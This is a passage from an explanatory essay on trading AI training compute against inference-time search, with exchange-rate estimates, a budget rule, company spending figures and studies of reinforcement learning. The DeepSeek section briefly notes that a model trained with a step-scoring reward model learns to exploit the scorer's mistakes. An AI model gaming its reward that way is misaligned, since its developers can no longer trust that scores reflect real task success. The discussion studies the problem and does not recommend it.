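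Actual models often depart from the rule. Ruiloba Portilla also compares OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, the larger of which took nine times as much compute to train as the smaller. But each model uses only some of its weights for each token, 5.1 billion in the larger and 3.6 billion in the smaller, so the larger needs only about 40% more compute per token. If the smaller model generated 14.4 times as many tokens as the larger, it would use about 10 times as much compute.

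The gpt-oss models also show how much the rate depends on the task. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents in conversations with customers, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model tended to gain more on harder benchmarks. These estimates each come from just two settings of reasoning effort, but they agree with Snell's result. On hard tasks, extra thinking is a poor substitute for training, and the better-trained model also makes better use of extra thinking.

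In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord proposed that each order of magnitude of inference compute is worth about 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training. By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference would perform like one trained with nearly 10^27. Ord warned that many methods stop helping long before a 10,000-fold increase. Ruiloba Portilla's data support the warning, since scores levelled off at some number of tokens for models released in every half-year examined.

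| Estimate | Extra inference needed to replace a tenfold increase in training |
|---|---|
| Jones, Hex | about 15× the compute |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, AlphaCode | about 30× the compute |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, cheaply checked tasks | about 100× the compute |
| Forethought, general rule | about 27× the compute |
| Ruiloba Portilla, GPQA | about 14× the tokens, perhaps 5–10× the compute |

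### Training a model that will answer many times

All these comparisons take the trained models as given. A developer who knows in advance that software will sample each answer many times can train a different model. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* works out which one, by adding a term for repeated sampling to the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

L measures error and falls as the chance of at least one correct answer rises. N is the number of weights in the model, D the number of training tokens and k the number of samples. E is the error that would remain however large N, D and k became, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Making the model bigger, training it on more text and drawing more samples all reduce the error, with diminishing returns.

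Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations, and drawing k samples takes about 2 × N × k for each token position in the answer. Both are proportional to N, so a developer who halves the model's size can train on twice as much text and draw twice as many samples for the same money. The Chinchilla rule of about 20 training tokens per weight balances model size against training text but leaves out sampling. When the budget also covers repeated sampling, the best model is much smaller than the rule suggests and is trained for much longer.

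To fit the formula, the researchers used 106 versions of models with 5 million to 901 million weights, including 21 that they had trained for unusually long. They then compared the best of the long-trained models with the best conventional ones, allowing the same computation for training and the same for inference:

| Task | Small model, trained for longer | Conventional model |
|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 49.9% (37 million weights) | 27.3% (455 million) |
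| Simple reasoning | 57.9% (37 million) | 18.4% (901 million) |
| Simple knowledge | 14.6% (84 million) | 5.8% (901 million) |
| Easy science questions (ARC-Easy) | 0.14% (149 million) | 0.07% (611 million) |

On LAMBADA, the inference budget allowed about 27 samples from the small model, which had trained on roughly 3,100 tokens per weight, or two from the conventional one, which had trained on about 20. The long-trained models won on all eight tasks. They also won on the three tasks where the researchers trained every model further on examples, though long-trained models are harder to adapt and the best size moved back slightly towards the conventional one.

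The advantage is real, but these were tiny models on simple tasks, and both kinds did very badly on some of them. The percentages are pass@k scores, which count a problem as solved if any sample is correct. In practice, a scorer would have to find that sample among 27 from the small model but only two from the larger one, so an unreliable scorer would remove some of the advantage.

Developers were already training smaller models on more data. Meta trained the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, about 290 per weight. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that new models shrink by about 40% a year relative to the size the Chinchilla rule recommends. Small models are cheaper to run even when they answer only once, so this trend does not show that developers are planning for repeated sampling.

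### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published two graphs of the model's accuracy on AIME. One showed accuracy rising with the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other with the compute used for each answer. Both horizontal axes were logarithmic and had no numbers.

*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) estimates the graphs' missing compute scales and compares the slopes. Each graph appears to cover a hundredfold increase in compute. Over that range, inference raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The slope for reinforcement learning is roughly half as steep, so it would need a 10,000-fold increase to match a hundredfold increase in inference. Ten times as much reinforcement learning is worth about three times as much inference.

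Ord found some support in later models. A graph for o1's successor, o3, showed accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. On other benchmarks, o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, and o3 about three times as many to match GPT-5. Ord assumes that o3 and GPT-5 each had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as the model before.

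Ord then estimated that reinforcement learning would have to grow a millionfold to match a hundredfold increase in pre-training. This estimate is weaker because it assumes that a hundredfold increase in training is worth 1,000 times as much inference. Ord cites Jones for that figure, but Jones's rate of 15 times as much inference for each tenfold increase in training gives only about 225.

Scaling up reinforcement learning was worthwhile at first, even though it improved models little per unit of compute, because developers had used so little of it. If it makes up 1% of training compute, a tenfold increase adds less than 10% to the total. Once it equals pre-training, as a chart from xAI suggested it did for Grok 4 in July 2025, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord concluded that the gains reinforcement learning could deliver for little extra compute were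 nearly exhausted, and that most further gains would have to come from longer reasoning.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that a few points on two unlabelled graphs cannot support such a firm ratio. Methods have also improved since o1. In one study at much smaller scale, a newer reinforcement-learning algorithm had more than twice the slope of an older one, which would be enough to close the gap Ord found. However, Epoch AI also noted that Ord's inference figures mostly leave out repeated sampling, so inference may improve results even more for the same compute than Ord says.

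The reply also pointed out that newer models quickly come to need less thinking for the same result. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 could reach the same score with about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell to about a third. Ord's argument is about the cost of each new advance, so it can hold even if old achievements become cheap. Earlier that month, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord had said that all forms of compute scaling are inefficient, because steady gains require exponentially growing inputs.

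Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained language models with up to 1 billion weights on human chess games, taught them to write out possible lines of play, and then used reinforcement learning to reward them for solving puzzles. Models with more pre-training improved faster under reinforcement learning, which suggests that no single rate of improvement applies to all models. A 1-billion-weight model trained on mathematical text also improved faster after longer pre-training. As the total budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% for a chess model with 20 million weights.

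Shen and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning clearly raised the share of puzzles a model solved in one attempt. But for all except the smallest model, it hardly changed the share solved at least once in 16 attempts, and more pre-training was often the better way to raise that share. Much of the benefit was therefore greater reliability on puzzles the models could already solve with repeated sampling. On some hard puzzles, however, the models learned to find moves they had almost never proposed before.

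### Where the gains level off in current models

In March 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that, since November 2025, the leading models working on hacking tasks have been able to make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than before. Before then, most models soon stopped benefiting from a longer run because they lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a mistake.

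AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) extended the measurements to other fields. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering by about 25%. On one of the two software benchmarks, scores were still rising at ten times the budget that published evaluations usually report. About 8% of AISI's own hacking tasks became solvable only with more than 10 million tokens, and some of those needed up to 50 million. The latest models were still improving on the hacking tasks beyond 100 million tokens.

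AISI also estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes 80% of the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best current models, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14. At the smaller budget, horizons had been doubling every 4.7 months as new models came out. At that rate, using 20 times as many tokens lengthened the horizon by as much as about 13 months of progress in models.

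Some of this reflects larger tasks rather than harder thinking about the same problem. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising inference costs: models may use more compute relative to what a person would cost for the same task, or they may take on larger tasks. AISI's data contain a good deal of the second. The fewest tokens any agent used to solve a task rose roughly in line with the time a person would need, from thousands for a minute's work to millions for an hour's. A small token budget therefore stops an agent partway through a long task, however well trained it is.

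Extra inference has also not made older models equal to newer ones. AISI found that newer models gain more from the same increase in inference budget, so the gap between generations widens as budgets grow. METR (2026), an organisation that measures how well AI systems handle long tasks, also sees some reason to think that new models reach scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached with any budget. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

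The harness affects where a curve flattens. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) made five models work until they had used up a set budget, and in all four fields it tested, performance generally rose at first and then levelled off or fell. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* gave its models 5 million to 30 million tokens and replaced older parts of the record with a summary whenever the model's current text passed 130,000 tokens. Without a step like this, a long run eventually fills the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once, and any further budget is useless.

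Feedback matters at least as much. AISI found the largest gains where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an attack. On HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions, the agent cannot do this, and every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

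## When it pays to train and when it pays to search

When either more training or more search could reach the required quality, the cheaper choice depends mainly on how often people will use the system. A developer pays for training once, but search adds to the cost of every query. Sampling 100 patches for one calendar bug costs far less than training a better model, but doing the same for each of a billion bugs may cost far more.

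### A rule for dividing the budget

Let T be the cost of training a model, I the cost of search for each query, and N the number of queries the model will answer. The total cost is T + N × I. Suppose that training and search trade at a constant rate, so that all combinations with the same value of K perform equally well:

T^a × I = K

The exponent a is the number of orders of magnitude of search that one order of magnitude of training replaces. In Jones's Hex experiments, a tenfold increase in training replaced about a 15-fold increase in search, so a was about 1.18.

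To find the cheapest combination, replace I with K / T^a, so that the total cost depends only on T. Spending one more dollar on training then saves a × N × K / T^(a+1) dollars of search, or a × N × I / T. More training is worthwhile until that saving falls to one dollar, which happens when

T = a × N × I

The training budget should therefore be a times the total search budget. With Jones's figure, training takes 54% of the money and search 46%, however many queries there are. By the first equation, the best amount of search per query is then proportional to N^(−a/(1+a)), or N^(−0.54). A hundredfold rise in use cuts it about twelvefold and raises the best training budget about eightfold.

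The following table applies the rule to invented prices:

| Queries | Training | Search per query | All search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $1.4 million | $1.20 | $1.2 million | $2.6 million |
| 100 million | $11.8 million | $0.10 | $10 million | $21.8 million |
| 10 billion | $98 million | $0.008 | $83 million | $181 million |

All three systems give equally good answers. If the developer kept the middle system and use grew to 10 billion queries, the total cost would be about $1 billion instead of $181 million.

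This is an illustration, since Jones measured the rate on small boards in one game. The rates estimated for language models imply that a hundredfold rise in use should cut search per query by a factor of between 7 and 22, which differs from the result using Jones's rate, but not wildly.

The rule also assumes that quality stays fixed, but AI companies do not keep it fixed. Rearranging the rule shows that the best amount of search per query is proportional to T / N, the training budget per query. A developer who wants better answers to the same number of queries should therefore raise training and search by the same factor. Search per query should shrink only if the number of queries grows faster than the training budget.

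### What the rule leaves out

Training and search can replace each other only up to a point. In Hex, more training stopped saving compute once the search had shrunk to a single position, and a language model has to write at least one answer. Training can therefore cut run-time compute twelvefold only if the system was using at least twelve times the minimum. On very hard problems, extra search eventually stops helping, and the developer then has to train a better model even if it will answer only a few queries.

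The choice also depends on how common and how valuable a query is. Training makes the whole model more expensive, but software can set the amount of search for each query separately. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives the example of spending 1,000 times as much on a hard mathematics problem as on a simpler one. For any piece of training, N is therefore the number of queries that it improves. Millions of people ask for similar small programs, so training a model to get them right first time soon pays for itself. A fault in one bank's payment system may come up only once. If finding it is worth $1 million, and another $5,000 of search raises the chance of finding it by one percentage point, the search is worth buying, but nobody would train a new model for that bug alone.

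A developer also has to choose T before knowing N. At the prices in the table, a developer who trains for 10 billion queries and gets 100 million pays about 4.5 times too much. One who trains for 100 million and gets 10 billion pays about 5.6 times too much. Training too little looks slightly worse, but a developer who does so can see the bills rising and train a better model partway through. A developer who trains too much can't get the money back. Uncertain demand is therefore a reason to begin with more search.

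Finally, N depends on how long the model stays in use. GPT-5 and its update GPT-5.1 were OpenAI's leading models for only four months, until GPT-5.2 replaced them in December 2025. If early replacement cuts a model's queries to a third, then by the rule each query should get about 1.8 times as much search. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimate in *Can AI companies become profitable?* that OpenAI took in about $6 billion during those months and spent $4 billion of it on inference. That left $2 billion, less than the roughly $5 billion OpenAI had spent on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's launch. However, some of that research will also improve later models.

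### Epoch AI's case for similar budgets

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* derives the same rule and concludes that AI companies should spend similar amounts on the two. Suppose a company uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference, and ten times as much training replaces ten times as much inference. The company could give its customers the same performance by using 10 units for each, which would cut the total from 101 units to 20. The exact exchange rate, a, matters little, because one budget should be more than ten times the other only if a is below 0.1 or above 10, and every estimate for language models is well inside that range.

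Each answer may come to involve little search even if the budgets are similar. In the table above, search takes 46% of the money in every row, but the amount spent on search per answer falls from $1.20 to less than a cent. A company could therefore spend heavily on inference even if its model answered every question almost at once.

Epoch AI assumes that a company can still exchange training for inference at its present scale and can predict demand. It thinks its conclusion would most plausibly fail if developers ran out of known ways to make this exchange. If training could offer no further savings, growing use could push inference spending far above training spending. Epoch AI also notes that compute gets cheaper over time, which favours inference because the developer buys it later.

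In a separate analysis of what it calls the "train once, deploy many" property of AI, Epoch AI uses the exchange to estimate how much work a company's chips can do. Output is proportional to I × T^c, where I is total inference compute, T is training compute, and c is around 1. Doubling inference compute doubles output because twice as many copies of the model can work. Doubling training compute as well makes each copy more productive, so if c is 1, output quadruples. For a fixed amount of compute, output is highest when T = c × I, which is again close to an even split. A company that gets more chips should therefore train a better model and run more copies of it.

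Output can grow in proportion to inference compute when copies of a model do separate jobs, such as answering different customers, and enough people want those jobs done. Proportional growth is a poor assumption when all the copies work on one problem, because repeated sampling gives diminishing returns. Epoch AI accepts that training and inference compute can usually be exchanged over only a few orders of magnitude, and it leaves out the fall in prices that so much extra output could cause.

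### How AI companies divide their compute

Reported spending broadly fits the prediction of similar budgets, though the categories are rough. "R&D compute" in this table covers experiments and other research as well as training:

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 2.8 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | 1 |
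| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 1.5 |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 3.7 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 20 |

OpenAI's 2024 inference figure comes from Epoch AI, which drew on press reports. For 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes a roughly even split, and its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports of $16 billion in total spending on cloud compute. The last three rows come from a breakdown of company spending by Epoch AI, which calls its Anthropic figures somewhat speculative.

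Z.ai, a Chinese developer, is far from parity. It had only $27 million of revenue in the period, so it may have been training for customers it hoped to win later. It also publishes most of its models, which other people can run at their own expense.

The result depends on what counts as training. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs that produced OpenAI's released models took only about 10% of its R&D compute spending in 2024, or roughly $500 million. The shares were about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data, unreleased models and other research. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, which was more than three times its spending on final training runs but just over a third of its spending on all R&D compute. With Jones's exchange rate, the best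 training budget for that much inference would be $2.1 billion. This lies between the two measures of training, so we can't tell from these accounts whether OpenAI was training too much or too little.

OpenAI's published finances show spending on both research and inference growing fast, though the figures include other costs, such as salaries. According to TechSpot, research and development rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, and the cost of revenue, which is largely inference, rose from $2.65 billion to $7.5 billion. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple the 2025 amount. Sacra, a private-company research firm, reports a projection of $14.1 billion for inference in 2026. Together, these two figures would leave more than 70% of that compute for research and training, though they come from different sources and may rest on different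 assumptions.

A single training run can depart far from any long-term balance, as GPT-5's did. OpenAI very likely used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to new methods for training models to reason, which made the later stages of training (post-training) much more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training could match one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the older post-training.

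OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model the size of GPT-4.5. But experiments on large models take more time and compute, and rivals were already ahead in coding. Epoch AI lists cheaper inference as another possible reason for choosing a smaller model, but is unsure how much it mattered, because OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one. The need to release quickly probably affected the decision more than the number of queries GPT-5 would answer. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training could not keep growing so fast without taking up much of the budget.

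### Falling prices, scarce memory and waiting time

The best split between training and inference changes only when one becomes cheaper relative to the other. If both become ten times cheaper, the split stays the same, so cheaper computing does not by itself favour search.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. A score of 75% on the GPQA science questions cost about 30 cents a question with a version of OpenAI's o3 in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for about 0.04 cents. Prices fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a given score. The fall reflects both cheaper tokens and better models that need fewer of them, so part of it comes from training replacing search.

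Low prices also increase use. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that usage is growing faster than compute costs are falling, so total spending keeps rising. If people mostly ask more questions of the same kind, N rises and the rule favours training. If they give models harder tasks, the best amount of search per task may also rise.

Chips have meanwhile become scarcer. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% that year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes that quarter's $567 million operating loss to $5 billion spent on short-term compute. When a company has no spare chips, searching more for one customer means serving fewer others. Ord points out that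 if a new model needs 100 times as much inference for each task, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks.

Search also uses chips less efficiently than training. In pre-training, a chip processes many tokens of existing text at once, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. When a model writes an answer, each new token depends on the one before. For every token, the chip has to fetch the model's weights and the stored activations for the earlier text from memory, and it may do little arithmetic with them. A chip serving many users together can use each fetch of the weights for all of them, but each user's stored activations take up additional memory. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, reports that long agent conversations can fill a chip's fast memory, forcing operators to move some of this data to slower memory. An exchange rate measured in arithmetic operations, like Jones's,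 therefore understates the cost of search. If an operation costs twice as much in inference as in training, the best amount of search falls by about 31%.

New hardware is reducing this disadvantage. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold, while ordinary computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The agent estimate accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. If inference costs fell in line with the first measure and training costs in line with the second, inference would have become about 1.8 times cheaper relative to training. Under the rule, each query should then get about 36% more search.

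Search also makes users wait. At 100 tokens a second, a model takes almost 17 minutes to write 100,000 tokens of reasoning. This may be fine for a scientific problem but not for a customer on the telephone. Sampling in parallel is quicker, but the samples can't build on one another. An operator can also speed up each user's output, but can then usually serve fewer users on the same chips. The testing company Artificial Analysis therefore measures how many agents a system can run per megawatt of power while meeting set targets for speed and for the delay before the first token. Training causes no such delay for users, though it may hold up the model's release by months.

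### Who pays

The rule adds the costs of training and search as if one party paid both, but a developer pays for training and often charges customers for inference. If customers pay by the token, long reasoning brings in revenue, so the developer has less reason to train the model to do without it. Competition limits this incentive, because a rival may offer equally good answers with fewer tokens.

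With a subscription or a free service, the developer pays for every extra token. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI used 40% to 50% of its inference compute in 2025 to serve free users, which gives it a strong reason to keep search short for them. It can offer more search to users who will pay for it. According to Ord, OpenAI charges ten times as much for access to the version of its models that uses the most inference.

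A business that builds an outer loop around another company's model faces different costs from the model's developer, so search can pay for the business on a task where training would pay for the developer. The developer has already paid to train the model, and the business may have only a few thousand queries of its own and no practical way to retrain it. More search is then one of the few ways the business can get better answers. But the developer may receive similar queries from thousands of such businesses, enough to make training worthwhile.

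Ord also expects a shift towards inference to change the AI industry. AI companies have resembled software companies, with high development costs and low costs for each additional customer, which tends to leave only a few competitors. If each answer costs more to produce, large companies lose some of their advantage of scale, and smaller ones may be able to compete.

### Searching now to search less later

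A developer can also use search to produce training data. Ord distinguishes inference-at-deployment, which answers a user's request, from inference-during-training, whose results the developer trains a model on. The same search helps one customer once at deployment but can improve every later answer of the same kind when used during training.

AlphaGo Zero, like AlphaZero, improved in rounds. In each round, its network learned from its own searches and then guided stronger ones. Ord calculates that the program went through about 1,160 rounds of 25,000 games each. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

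Developers can use a similar cycle for language models, particularly where a program can check the answers. Suppose a model fixes a certain kind of bug in 5% of attempts. The developer samples 90 patches for each of 10,000 practice bugs, tests them thoroughly and trains the model on those that pass. If the success rate rises to 50%, seven attempts give a 99% chance of a fix, which used to take 90. The practice took 900,000 attempts, and each later bug takes 83 fewer, so the attempts saved make up for the practice after about 11,000 bugs, not counting the compute used for training. The developer can then use the saved compute on bugs that the model used to fix only once in 1,000 attempts. Each kind of task needs less search over time, but the developer may search as much as ever because it keeps moving on to harder tasks.

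Training and search are hard to separate in company accounts. According to Ord, reports suggest that OpenAI produced training data for o3 by running o1 many times. Such computation is search when the developer runs it, but counts as training compute for the model that learns from it. Researchers inside the companies also use more and more inference. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, valued their use of coding agents at the prices OpenAI charges customers. A large R&D budget therefore does not show that a company has stopped relying on search, because more of the search may be happening inside the company, where outsiders see only the finished model.

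Competitors can train on the results too. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's statement that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. If a company sells answers that took a lot of search to find, a rival may be able to buy some of them and train its own model to produce similar ones directly. The first company's spending on search then also reduces its rival's costs.

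In October 2025, Ord was unsure how much repeated rounds of search and training would improve language models. The gains might level off quickly, each round might need a larger model, or the method might work only in fields such as mathematics and programming. The savings also depend on whether a model trained on search results can do as well without searching.

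## Whether a model can absorb the loop around it

Internalisation means training a model to do by itself what an outer loop used to do around it. Developers mainly attempt this either by running the loop on practice problems and training the model to imitate the transcripts, or by using reinforcement learning to reward good outcomes and letting the model find its own way to reach them. Imitation requires a loop that already works. Reinforcement learning can start with only a scorer, but the model must sometimes succeed for there to be anything to reward.

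### DeepSeek's abandoned searches

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1 and described its attempts to build one, including an early method close to AlphaZero's. Its researchers had a model mark the steps of its answers, ran Monte Carlo tree search over those steps with a value model as guide, trained both models on the results and repeated the cycle.

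The cycle did not keep improving the model. A chess position offers a few dozen moves, but a language model can continue a text in vastly more ways. When DeepSeek capped the number of continuations, the search could get stuck on mediocre answers. A good value model was also hard to train, and its errors affected every step of the search. DeepSeek concluded that tree search could improve answers at run time with a value model trained beforehand, but that using the search to improve the model repeatedly remained a major challenge.

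DeepSeek also tried process reward models, which score each step of a solution, but general reasoning has no obvious unit to count as a step. Automatic labels for the steps were poor, and people could not label enough of them. A model trained with such a scorer also learns to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

A much simpler method worked. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a version called R1-Zero, which the company trained by reinforcement learning alone, with rules that checked the final answer and the format. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and the training algorithm gave each one an "advantage":

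A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the answer's reward, m is the average reward of the 16 answers and s is their standard deviation. Suppose a right answer has a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. If 4 of the 16 are right, each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm makes answers with positive advantages more probable and the others less probable. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question.

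R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers in training, and its accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning grew much longer, although the reward did not depend on length, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches. DeepSeek had given up the explicit search tree, but the model learned to do some search within its written reasoning. An outer loop still helped, since taking the most common of several answers raised accuracy to 86.7%.

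Imitation worked even better for a smaller model. More than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning brought a Qwen model with 32 billion weights to 47.0% on AIME. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model to imitate about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, so that it could copy reasoning the stronger model had already discovered, it reached 72.6%.

Other researchers have since returned to tree search. *DeepSearch* (2025) builds it into reinforcement learning, so the search helps produce the training examples.

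### Does reinforcement learning add ability or concentrate it?

R1-Zero may have learned to solve new problems, or it may have become reliable at problems it could already solve sometimes. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed DeepSeek's paper for *Nature*, described the second possibility in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. If the right answer is among the 15 most probable answers of the base model, which has had only pre-training, further training can make it the most probable one. In that case, reinforcement learning absorbs a loop that samples many answers and picks the right one, but the trained model can't solve any problem that the loop couldn't.

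Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing base models with the same models after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts on the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version.

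To measure how much of the loop the model had absorbed in training, Yue and colleagues also compared the trained model's score on one attempt with the base model's score on 256. The gap remained large under all six reinforcement-learning algorithms they tried. The base model in a loop with a perfect verifier could therefore still score much higher than the trained model on a single attempt.

Some of the base models' success might be luck, because a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an answer only if it was right and another language model judged the reasoning correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-weight model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

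Yue and colleagues had checked by hand whether the base model was reaching correct answers by luck, and found that it rarely was. The model solved 25 of the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions, and produced at least one sound solution for 24 of them. But their check covered few problems, and Wen's depends on the judge. Programming should settle the matter, since a wrong program rarely passes every test by luck, but those results conflict too. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern as in mathematics, whereas Wen and colleagues cite a later model that kept its lead.

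The pattern also appears when models act as agents. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 base models with their publicly released post-trained versions on three benchmarks that require several rounds of tool use. The base models ran in a light harness with a simple prompt and a lenient parser for tool commands. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Google's largest Gemma 4 base model solved over 85% of tasks at least once in 128 attempts, and its post-trained version solved 56%.

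| Gemma 4 31B on WebShop, 128 attempts per task | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks it always solved | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Tasks it sometimes solved | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Tasks it never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

Post-training made the model reliable on a quarter of the tasks but left it unable to solve many others. This helps a user who wants one answer but hurts a business that can verify answers cheaply and pay for many attempts. The comparison of released models does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because those models had also received other kinds of training that narrow a model's output. However, Oh and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on a single kind of task also reduced how much a model gained from repeated attempts. They switched off extended reasoning in the post-trained models for most of their tests, which may have held those models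 back.

The advantage formula helps explain why training can lose solutions. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 answers contains a success only 1.6% of the time. Meanwhile, rewards on other problems keep changing the model. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that rare solutions can disappear before training has rewarded them often enough. Zhou therefore holds the model close to its original behaviour on problems where such a loss is likely, which improved results on competition mathematics whether the model had one attempt or many.

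### When training reaches beyond the base model

In some controlled experiments, reinforcement learning produces abilities that repeated sampling would have been very unlikely to find. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small Transformer to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time. For example, one rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a". The model then had to reduce long strings to a single target letter within 256 tokens. The harder problems needed more single steps than would fit within that limit.

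Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts each. Afterwards, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules into shortcuts, such as turning "bae" straight into "a". The researchers knew every rule, so they could confirm that these shortcuts were valid.

They also trained the model to imitate its own successful answers, which worked less well than reinforcement learning. A successful answer may contain an invalid step that happened to do no harm, and imitation copies that step too. Reinforcement learning also compares successes with failures on the same problem, so it discourages steps that appear mostly in failures.

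The experiment also worked on a pre-trained language model. Qwen3-4B learned to simplify logic circuits that were too long to handle one step at a time. At four increasing levels of difficulty, with 40 circuits each, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 within 16 attempts, while the starting model had rarely succeeded in 1,024. However, these problems were hard because of the token limit, and with a higher limit the starting model might have solved many of them step by step. Training taught the model to do several steps at once and write fewer of them down.

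Ordinary reinforcement learning cannot learn from a problem on which every attempt fails, but first training the model to imitate a few worked solutions can help. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a stronger model to write solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what their model could solve. They trained the weaker model on those solutions, then applied reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the original models. Reinforcement learning without the solutions lowered it by 0.5 points.

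Better rewards can also help. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that if the reward is accurate and gives enough feedback along the way, training can teach behaviour the base model almost never shows. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model trained in stages reached a perfect score on a family of artificial puzzles that required new strategies.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the answer to the dispute depends on what the base model can already do. Qu trained three small models on two operations, one that moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end and one that adds three to the first digit. The models performed each operation almost perfectly, but on test problems that combined them, none found a correct solution in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning then failed to improve two of the models. The third improved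 to 47.6% because, according to the training logs, it had been able to solve 6 of the 2,000 practice problems at least once.

With only 100 worked examples of combined operations, one of the two models that had not improved could solve 6.4% of the problems on a single attempt, and reinforcement learning then raised that to 45.2%. The model already knew the individual operations, but it had to combine them successfully at least occasionally before rewards could make it do so reliably.

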